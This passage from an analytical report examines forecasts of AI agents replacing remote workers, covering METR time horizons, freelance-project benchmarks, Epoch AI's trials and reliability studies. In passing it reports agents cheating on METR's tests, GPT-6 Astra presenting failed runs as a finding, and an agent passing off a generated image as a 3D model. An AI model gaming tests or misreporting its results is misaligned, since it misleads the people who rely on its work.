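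The choice of target can matter just as much. A forecaster who thinks an agent needs a horizon of one working year to replace an employee requires 3.6 more doublings than one who thinks a month is enough. That adds 13 months on the fast trend and 25 on the slow one, so two forecasters could disagree by two years even if they both accept every measurement METR has made.

These calculations all assume a constant doubling time, which many of the forecasters with the earliest dates reject. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait from 16 hours to a working year then falls from 25 months to about 19. The formula also gives an infinite horizon after 36 months, because infinitely many of these shrinking doublings fit into that time. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, the wait is about 34 months. There are too few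 recent models to tell these cases apart easily from measured horizons, so forecasters choose between them mainly by what they believe about AI research speeding itself up.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck and writes that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That may prove right, but METR measured a faster rate over about one year at one company, and one speedup is weak evidence that more will follow.

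### How far statisticians trust the trend

Any one model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry re-estimated recent horizons under other choices that seemed just as reasonable. He focused mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at 12 hours, because estimates for models near the top of the task suite depend most on these choices.

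| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Use a different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks whose solutions are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at about 7 hours |
| Count every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but 0–60% is possible |

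When Barry edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on easy tasks force it into a gentle slope, which also keeps the predicted success on long tasks high. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

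The horizon fell when Barry removed the public tasks, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. Even so, a few tasks that happen to suit a model can add hours to its horizon. The resulting error in forecast dates is modest, because a 40% cut in the horizon delays every date by less than three months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

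Some of the human times are estimates, and Barry calculates that 80% of these fall within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks look very long only because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. This inflates the horizons of the best models in particular. It is a bigger concern for the November update, where most of the human times are estimates.

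#### The doubling time is sturdier

If the estimated human time for every task were double the true time, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in the human times could distort the doubling time only if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on 29 November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by 4.3 months on the fast trend.

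ErnestScribbler also found an error that lowers METR's horizons, while most of the errors Barry found raise them. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people failed looks easier than it was. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. So it is unclear whether METR's figures are too high or too low overall.

METR's doubling time could still be too long, because METR may have assigned harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them faster than a typical expert would. If so, METR understates the length of the long tasks relative to the short ones, and task lengths are doubling faster than its trend line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

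#### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They used a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, based on who answered which questions correctly. Treating AI models as the students and tasks as the questions, they then measured how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

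The difficulty curve for AI rises in close to a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. These curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, on all twelve scores used.

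This does little to undermine the past trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models. When they rescaled their measure of ability and plotted it in place of the horizon, it almost exactly matched METR's original chart.

The finding is more damaging to forecasts, because the table above goes from 16 hours to 2,000, while the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed stop at about 30. They see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, as it does between two and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from a week to several months with only a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. METR's new tasks are longer, but most of the human times for them are estimates, which are a poor basis for deciding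 which is happening.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and reaches a compatible view. The method gives a useful summary, but the logistic curve is only a convenient shape, and the horizon depends on which people and problems the researchers chose. The method also doesn't explain why agents fail at longer tasks, so it can't explain why the length of tasks they can complete should keep growing at the same rate.

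### Why a one-month horizon is not a month of an employee's work

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. Its example is a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it would treat as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, if the bookkeeping practice's forty clients each need ten hours of work, the 400 hours are mostly a ten-hour task done forty times, or several shorter tasks each done forty times.

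An agent may therefore be able to do most of the practice's work long before its horizon reaches a month, so the job may not require a one-month horizon. That horizon may also not be enough, because even a month-long task would not test the agent's knowledge of the clients.

The people METR timed also differ from employees in that they came to each task with little or no background. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. An agent with a one-month horizon would succeed half the time at tasks that take a capable newcomer a month. An experienced employee would get more done in that month, and an employer would expect that person's big projects to succeed more than half the time.

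METR's original tasks are mostly technical, which leaves open whether the trend holds in other occupations. The tasks also have clear instructions and are scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are a matter of opinion. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for ignoring a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*.

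The same gap appears inside companies that know AI well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its staff give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), an author and investor, tried to measure the gap between horizons on METR's chart and horizons on real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

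Those ratios call for some caution because METR had not measured the models. Naam instead converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, so any error in the conversion carries into the result. Critics have also objected that Anthropic's models may be further ahead, and that employees sometimes give an AI tasks it could not possibly complete. Still, only a very large error would close a 33-fold gap.

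A fixed gap of that size only delays the forecast dates. Closing a factor of 33 to 41 takes a little over five doublings, which is about a year and a half if horizons on real work double every 3.6 months and about three years if they double every seven. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. In OpenAI's data, the horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate. But if horizons on real work do double more slowly, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend will give the wrong date, and forecasters will need to measure the real-work rate directly.

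## Does progress on software tasks carry over to other remote work?

Progress on software tasks carries over only partly. Agents are improving quickly at other remote work, but they started from a much lower level than in software, and their results vary greatly with the kind of work. By July 2026, the best agent tested on real freelance projects, many of them in design, video and architecture, matched the professional 15.8% of the time. Five months earlier, an older model matched or beat professionals 74% of the time on research and writing tasks devised by experts. The length of the work explains little of the difference.

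### A test made of paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a direct test of paid remote work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and kept the 43 that suited a standard test. They advertised in each category and paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, consisting of the brief, the files that came with it and the finished product. They collected 550 projects this way, added about 30 from work they found elsewhere online, and kept 240 after checking.

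The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. Half of the projects took less than 11.5 hours, and half cost less than $200. A few very large projects, some over 100 hours or $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The freelancers reported the hours themselves.

What the researchers left out matters as much for a forecast of remote workers. They excluded work that requires:

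- direct contact with the client, such as tutoring
- a team, such as project management
- an open-ended contract instead of a finished product
- the client's live systems, such as testing a website
- a long wait before anyone can judge the result, such as improving a site's search ranking

Employees spend much of the week on these things, so leaving them out probably overstates what agents can do. But the researchers also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them would have raised the scores. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all remote work that agents can do, and it could be too high or too low.

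Three evaluators compare each piece of an agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. They forgive minor faults if the freelancer's version has similar ones. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. A verdict took 11 minutes on average.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are a better reason to trust the early scores. They rechecked every success, and they reviewed 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to get slower and agreement to fall as agents' mistakes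 become harder to spot.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was released in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which succeeded on six projects. In late July 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Scale Labs' public RLI leaderboard. The project counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Conditions |
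|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Improved scaffold, much longer time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex with a critic agent, up to $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic agent, up to $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic agent, up to $150 |

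Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, only 218 of the 240 projects could be sent to evaluators before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% fits 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, which would mean it succeeded on three of those 22.

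With so few projects, 38 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

Better scaffolds and larger budgets account for some of the rise, but the published results don't separate their effect from that of better models. In the first round, agents using a desktop had one hour by default. Every agent had a budget of $30 a project, but agents spent $2.34 on average and always stopped before they reached the cap. The evaluators later added the critic agent that plays the client, and its objections give the agent doing the work a reason to use a larger budget.

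More time and more software seem to have done little on their own. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the evaluators had already provided both when they tested Opus 4.5, which succeeded on only nine projects. The critic may have mattered more. If the critic and the new budget explain the entire rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, they doubled the score. Fable 5 then nearly doubled it again in the same scaffold, though with three times the budget because its tokens cost more. By this rough estimate, better models still produced about a threefold improvement out of a sixfold total.

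The July figure is probably out of date because it predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and agents have since become better at operating graphical software, which many of the projects require. OpenAI reports that Astra, with an updated version of Codex, finishes tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. However, faster agents don't necessarily produce better work, and newer models don't always score higher on the index. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, lower than several older agents.

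### Longer projects are not harder for agents

METR calculates time horizons on the assumption that agents fail more often at work that takes people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on freelance projects, grouping them by how long the professionals had taken. For each AI model it plotted, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. It concluded that the time horizon model fits this work poorly and continues to report the automation rate instead.

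The formula shows how badly the model fits. If success barely changes with project length, β, the slope in METR's curve, has to be close to zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects that take 11.5 hours. The curve then falls from 19% on one-hour projects to 13% on 100-hour ones, and reaches 50% only for projects about two milliseconds long. That "time horizon" is not a useful measure of an agent that sometimes finishes a week's work. If success rises with length, β is negative and the agent does better on projects longer than its horizon than on shorter ones.

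The line is most likely flat because the index covers very different kinds of work. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game, but agents still can't do either. Other tasks, including some digital art and programming, take a person hours and an agent minutes. Plotting them all together can hide any effect of task length within each kind of work. A long animation may well be harder for an agent than a short one. Even the best agent also had only 38 successes to divide among the groups, too few to reveal a mild decline.

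Even with those reservations, the result undermines the simplest forecasts of AI remote workers, which use METR's doubling time to calculate when agents will be able to complete a month of work. On this index, agents already complete some 100-hour projects and fail at some two-hour ones, depending on the type of work, so a longer time horizon on software tasks would not by itself enable agents to complete the other projects.

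A forecaster could instead extrapolate from the automation rate. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success (successes per failure) rose about sevenfold. Two more rises of that size would take the rate to 58% in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028. If a doubling of the odds within that rise came from a one-off improvement in scaffolds, and only the remaining growth continues, the rates on those dates would be 41% and 72%. I wouldn't put much weight on either projection, because both depend on two measurements taken under different conditions, and the projects that agents still fail may be harder in ways we can't infer from the early successes.

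### How the work fails

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written reasons evaluators gave in about 400 early evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another case, a house looked different from one view to the next.

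The newer failures are subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise, a stone pointed at both ends, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' rings and might look acceptable at a glance. Up close, the prongs holding the stone were plain rounded stubs, which a professional jeweler would not have delivered.

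Another client sent a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 did best on the floor plans and 3D models, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its work on this project, its ring, or its advertising video for a tree-care company.

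Only someone who opens the 3D file can catch the fake. That is a problem for any company hoping to have agents check other agents, and the center measured how large a problem it is. It built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center tuned the judge until its overall verdict on four earlier models matched the human one, with a pass rate of about 3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

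| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the whole set of models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it passed two to three times as many projects as the humans did. The center says this is because judging such work requires the same skill with professional software that agents lack when they produce it. If so, the critic agent in the scaffold probably misses many of the faults that the judge missed.

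Code has a version of this problem too. METR's whole-work reviews and the rejected SWE-bench solutions showed that code that passes automatic tests may still be unacceptable. Models also sometimes pass by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated that cheating.

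Part of the gap between agents' scores on software and on other remote work comes from how the work is graded. Most published software scores count code that passes tests, while the freelance scores count only work a client would accept. If researchers held code to the client's standard, agents would look less advanced at software, and the freelance results would look less surprising.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

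Freelance projects come with a complete brief, but Epoch AI has tried something closer to employment by giving agents the work its own staff do. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had the best agents attempt a selection of tasks from his job. They failed every one, although Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI published the trial as a demonstration that others could copy by choosing real tasks that somebody does regularly, judging the results by eye and repeating the exercise as models improve.

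Ho's colleagues then turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment design. Each model received roughly the background a new hire would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

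The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected the models' work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

The missing 35% can matter more than the rest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but anyone who relied on the conclusion would have been misled. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, while a staff designer made a simple, readable one.

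Other tests also show that partial credit makes agents look closer to finishing work than they are. On Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.6 out of 100 but fully passed only 30.6% of 152 tasks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Partly finished work can still save time if finding and fixing its faults takes less time than starting again.

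Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing tasks that agents master makes the average score harder to interpret, because it could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the organization's work. A running count of the tasks handed over would be a better record of progress.

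Hong reported that newer models did not change the overall result in the later round, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 17 November. Eleven tasks at one research organization are a small sample, and many of them call for more judgment than ordinary office work does.

### Why GDPval scores are far higher

AI looks much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and had experts write 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators combines two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie.

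GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%, the top score Brand and Burnham list in February 2026. Much stronger models have come out since. Their article also compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

| Test | Main kind of work | Average human time | Files the agent receives | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
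|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research, writing, office documents | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | Human experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, law | 2 hours | Far more than the task needs | An AI model with a checklist | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio, 3D models | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | Human evaluators | 4% |

Differences between models don't explain the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. One version of GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, while GPT-5.2 at a lower effort setting scored 2.5% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. More effort might have raised the second score, but it is very unlikely to have closed the gap.

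Task length alone doesn't explain the differences in scores. The freelance projects take people four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, but the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all, and agents did much worse on them than on GDPval. Nor does the way instructions are supplied explain why agents scored higher on GDPval than on the freelance projects, since both tests give the agent everything it needs in one package.

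The form of the output is a better explanation, because models are generally weaker at visual and audio work than at text. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which models can write directly or produce with a short program. The freelance projects usually require visual or audio work. One requires the agent to build a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs and animate five of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours.

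Most APEX-Agents tasks also require text, so something else must explain the low scores. Mercor fills each agent's workspace with duplicate files, abandoned drafts and documents about other clients. Its experts also used AI to revise the tasks and make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffold holds agents back too, because it makes them choose among 79 special tools when ordinary code might work better. We therefore can't tell from the 30% score how much of the difficulty comes from messy files. Messy files are normal in an office, though, and GDPval's tasks don't include them.

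GDPval's judging may be more generous too. An expert asked for a preference can favor a polished document that a client might not use. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much OpenAI's judges thought like customers. About 5% of the tasks also require a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed, which is easier for an agent that can look up what happened.

GDPval still has some value as evidence because it covers more occupations than the other two tests, and drafting quotes, reports and replies takes up a good deal of office time. But even a perfect score would show only that agents can do separate, well-described pieces of that work. Brand and Burnham expect such an agent to change people's jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with workers spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

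### Which work suits agents

Agents do best when the instructions are complete, the result is easy to check and they can make it with software they operate well.

At Epoch AI, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis tasks with a defined goal, and worst when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what was worth investigating. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. Models with freely downloadable weights had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

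An agent can check whether a program runs or a column of figures adds up, and try again if it finds a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not verify their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking the result means viewing it from several angles or clicking through it.

Agents would probably do better on the freelance tests with better software, even without any change to the model. The tests ran on Linux, an operating system on which Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Some early agents relied on a video generator that could not reliably render text. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and on 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse, which also suggests that tools matter, though the difference was only two projects.

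The right tool can sometimes make up for the lack of an objective check. The early successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game, none of which has a single right answer. A generative tool can produce each almost whole, so the agent doesn't have to keep dozens of parts consistent. Other successes, including reports, data collection from websites and interactive charts, were more like programming.

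These rules may become less useful as models improve. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts and are harder to describe. Employers will find it harder to know in advance which jobs not to give such an agent.

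In the bookkeeping practice, matching the café's bank statement to its ledger meets all three conditions. The agent has both files, the totals must agree, and it can do the work with a spreadsheet or a short program. A letter explaining to the owner why the tax bill has gone up is easy to write in a word processor, but there is no total to check the explanation against, so the bookkeeper would still need to read the letter before sending it.

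## Are agents becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised?

Agents became much more consistent during 2026, but nobody has shown that they can do hours of work correctly 99% of the time. The usual objection to leaving them unsupervised is less about their average scores than about failures nobody can predict. Suppose an agent reconciles the accounts of the bookkeeping practice's forty clients each month and gets two wrong, a 95% success rate. If the practice knew which two, a bookkeeper could redo only those. Otherwise somebody has to check all forty. Raising the success rate to 97.5% would halve the errors but save almost no checking. Average success could therefore rise for years while a person still had to check everything, unless failures became very rare or easy to predict.

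### A constant rate of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how reliability falls as tasks get longer. A long task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. If the risk is the same in every hour of work, counted in the time a human would take, then

p = (1/2)^(t/h),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, with h as the half-life.

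An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of ruining the task in each hour. The model predicts that it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 90% on tasks of 2.4 hours, and 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, close to the best METR reported in November, the model still predicts 99% success only on tasks of 35 minutes.

The model fits METR's measurements only roughly, and it fits some agents badly. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. The fit is better for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, whose 80% horizons are a little over a quarter of their 50% ones, based on slopes estimated in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). It is much worse for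 Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives only a little over one. Some of that gap comes from the shape of METR's curve, since Barry's note for METR shows that the 80% horizon almost doubles if the agent's failures on very short tasks are left out.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k). This is the same as the original model when k is 1. If k is lower, success falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than in the original model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was significantly below 1 for every agent. It was usually about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people.

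The choice of formula matters most at high reliability. These are the task lengths each one gives for an agent with a 16-hour horizon:

| Formula | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Hamilton's formula, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | 3.2 hours | 75 minutes | 5 minutes |

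Hamilton's formula and METR's curve give answers that differ by about a factor of two at an 80% success rate and a factor of 17 at 99%. Both fit the existing data about equally well, so the data can't show which 99% figure is right.

Zhao shows that a k below 1 doesn't necessarily mean an agent is less likely to fail after surviving the first few hours of a long job. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It fails nearly all the hard tasks once they last ten hours, so making tasks longer still adds only a few failures, among the easy ones. The overall success curve flattens even though the hourly risk of failure never changes within any task.

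Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no agent whose failure rate clearly fell during a task, so it isn't safe to assume that an agent needs less checking late in a long job. For the five strongest agents in METR's older data, the failure rate appeared to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. But that result depends on assumptions that the data can't test, and in the newer data it disappears for all ten of the strongest agents if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing.

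### The case for a plateau

The best-known evidence that reliability has lagged comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. They scored three things from 0 to 1 and averaged them:

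- **Consistency.** If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's score is (2p − 1)². It is 1 when all the runs succeed or all fail, and falls towards 0 as they approach an even split. The researchers combine this with measures of whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness.** This is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail.
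- **Predictability.** The agent states its confidence after each task. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but disastrous errors.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and tiny ones on the general assistant tasks. Agents got better at stating a realistic overall level of confidence, but they did not consistently get better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes. A supervisor needs that difference in confidence to check only the doubtful work.

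Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares each of an agent's successes with each of its failures and measures how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54, so its confidence would be almost no help in choosing which of the forty sets of books to check.

The plateau in the overall score is less convincing, because the scoring partly creates it. An agent would score 1 for consistency when it always fails a task, 0 when it improves to succeeding half the time, and 1 again when it always succeeds. On the tracker, an agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 71% accuracy scores 0.71. Robustness also had little room to rise, because it was already close to its maximum.

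Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy, arguing that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different supervision. One might fail the same known tasks every time, so a company can keep those for people, while the other fails different tasks on each run. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a consistency score could stay flat even if the number of failures fell sharply.

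### Newer models are more consistent

In late November 2026, the Princeton tracker still had no models from the second half of the year. Other tests include models from that period and repeat the consistency measurement, though not the whole study.

The most useful study is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Microsoft and four universities. The team gave agents 507 business requests, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and access to company software. A simulated customer or employee supplied some of the facts only when the agent asked. A program then checked the company's records, so an agent could not pass just by saying it had finished. Each agent tried every request 20 times.

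| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

GPT-5.4 had a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra, but it sometimes passed and sometimes failed on more than twice as many tasks. A company that looked only at average scores would pick the agent that is harder to supervise. With Astra, the company could run a trial, hand over the tasks that the agent always passed and keep people on the rest.

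The number of tasks with mixed results fell by two thirds between GPT-5.2 and Astra, which came out less than a year apart, so consistency is unlikely to have plateaued. Progress was uneven, however, as GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent than GPT-5.4.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the bookkeeping practice. It tested agents on filling in 45 audit spreadsheets for six invented companies, each with about 179 files of records. The best model passed 69% of the time on a single attempt, and passed 44% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every task, it would have passed only about 5% of the tasks all eight times, so most of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A pass doesn't guarantee an error-free audit, because the graders checked only about ten items in each spreadsheet.

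Agents are much more consistent at some kinds of work than others. On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which involve long chains of requests to other software, the strongest models' success rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed five times in a row instead of once. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, success rates fell by about 31 points when agents had to pass all five attempts instead of at least one. The second comparison is more demanding, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

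Robustness looks worse in newer tests than in Princeton's. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tests agents on the same tasks in a clean software environment and in one with added hazards. The five models that did best in the clean environment fell from 92.9% to 46.3% in the hazardous one. Princeton's scores were probably high because its disturbances were mild. Astra ranked fifth in the clean environment but first in the hazardous one, so a company can't rely on a clean trial to choose its agent.

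### When review and retries help

People make mistakes too, so agents don't have to be perfect to work unsupervised. Barry's note for METR cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Accounting firms deal with such errors by having a second person review the work. Agents can also review one another's work, and can try again without getting tired. How reliable the result is depends on how well the reviewer detects errors and how likely a new attempt is to avoid them.

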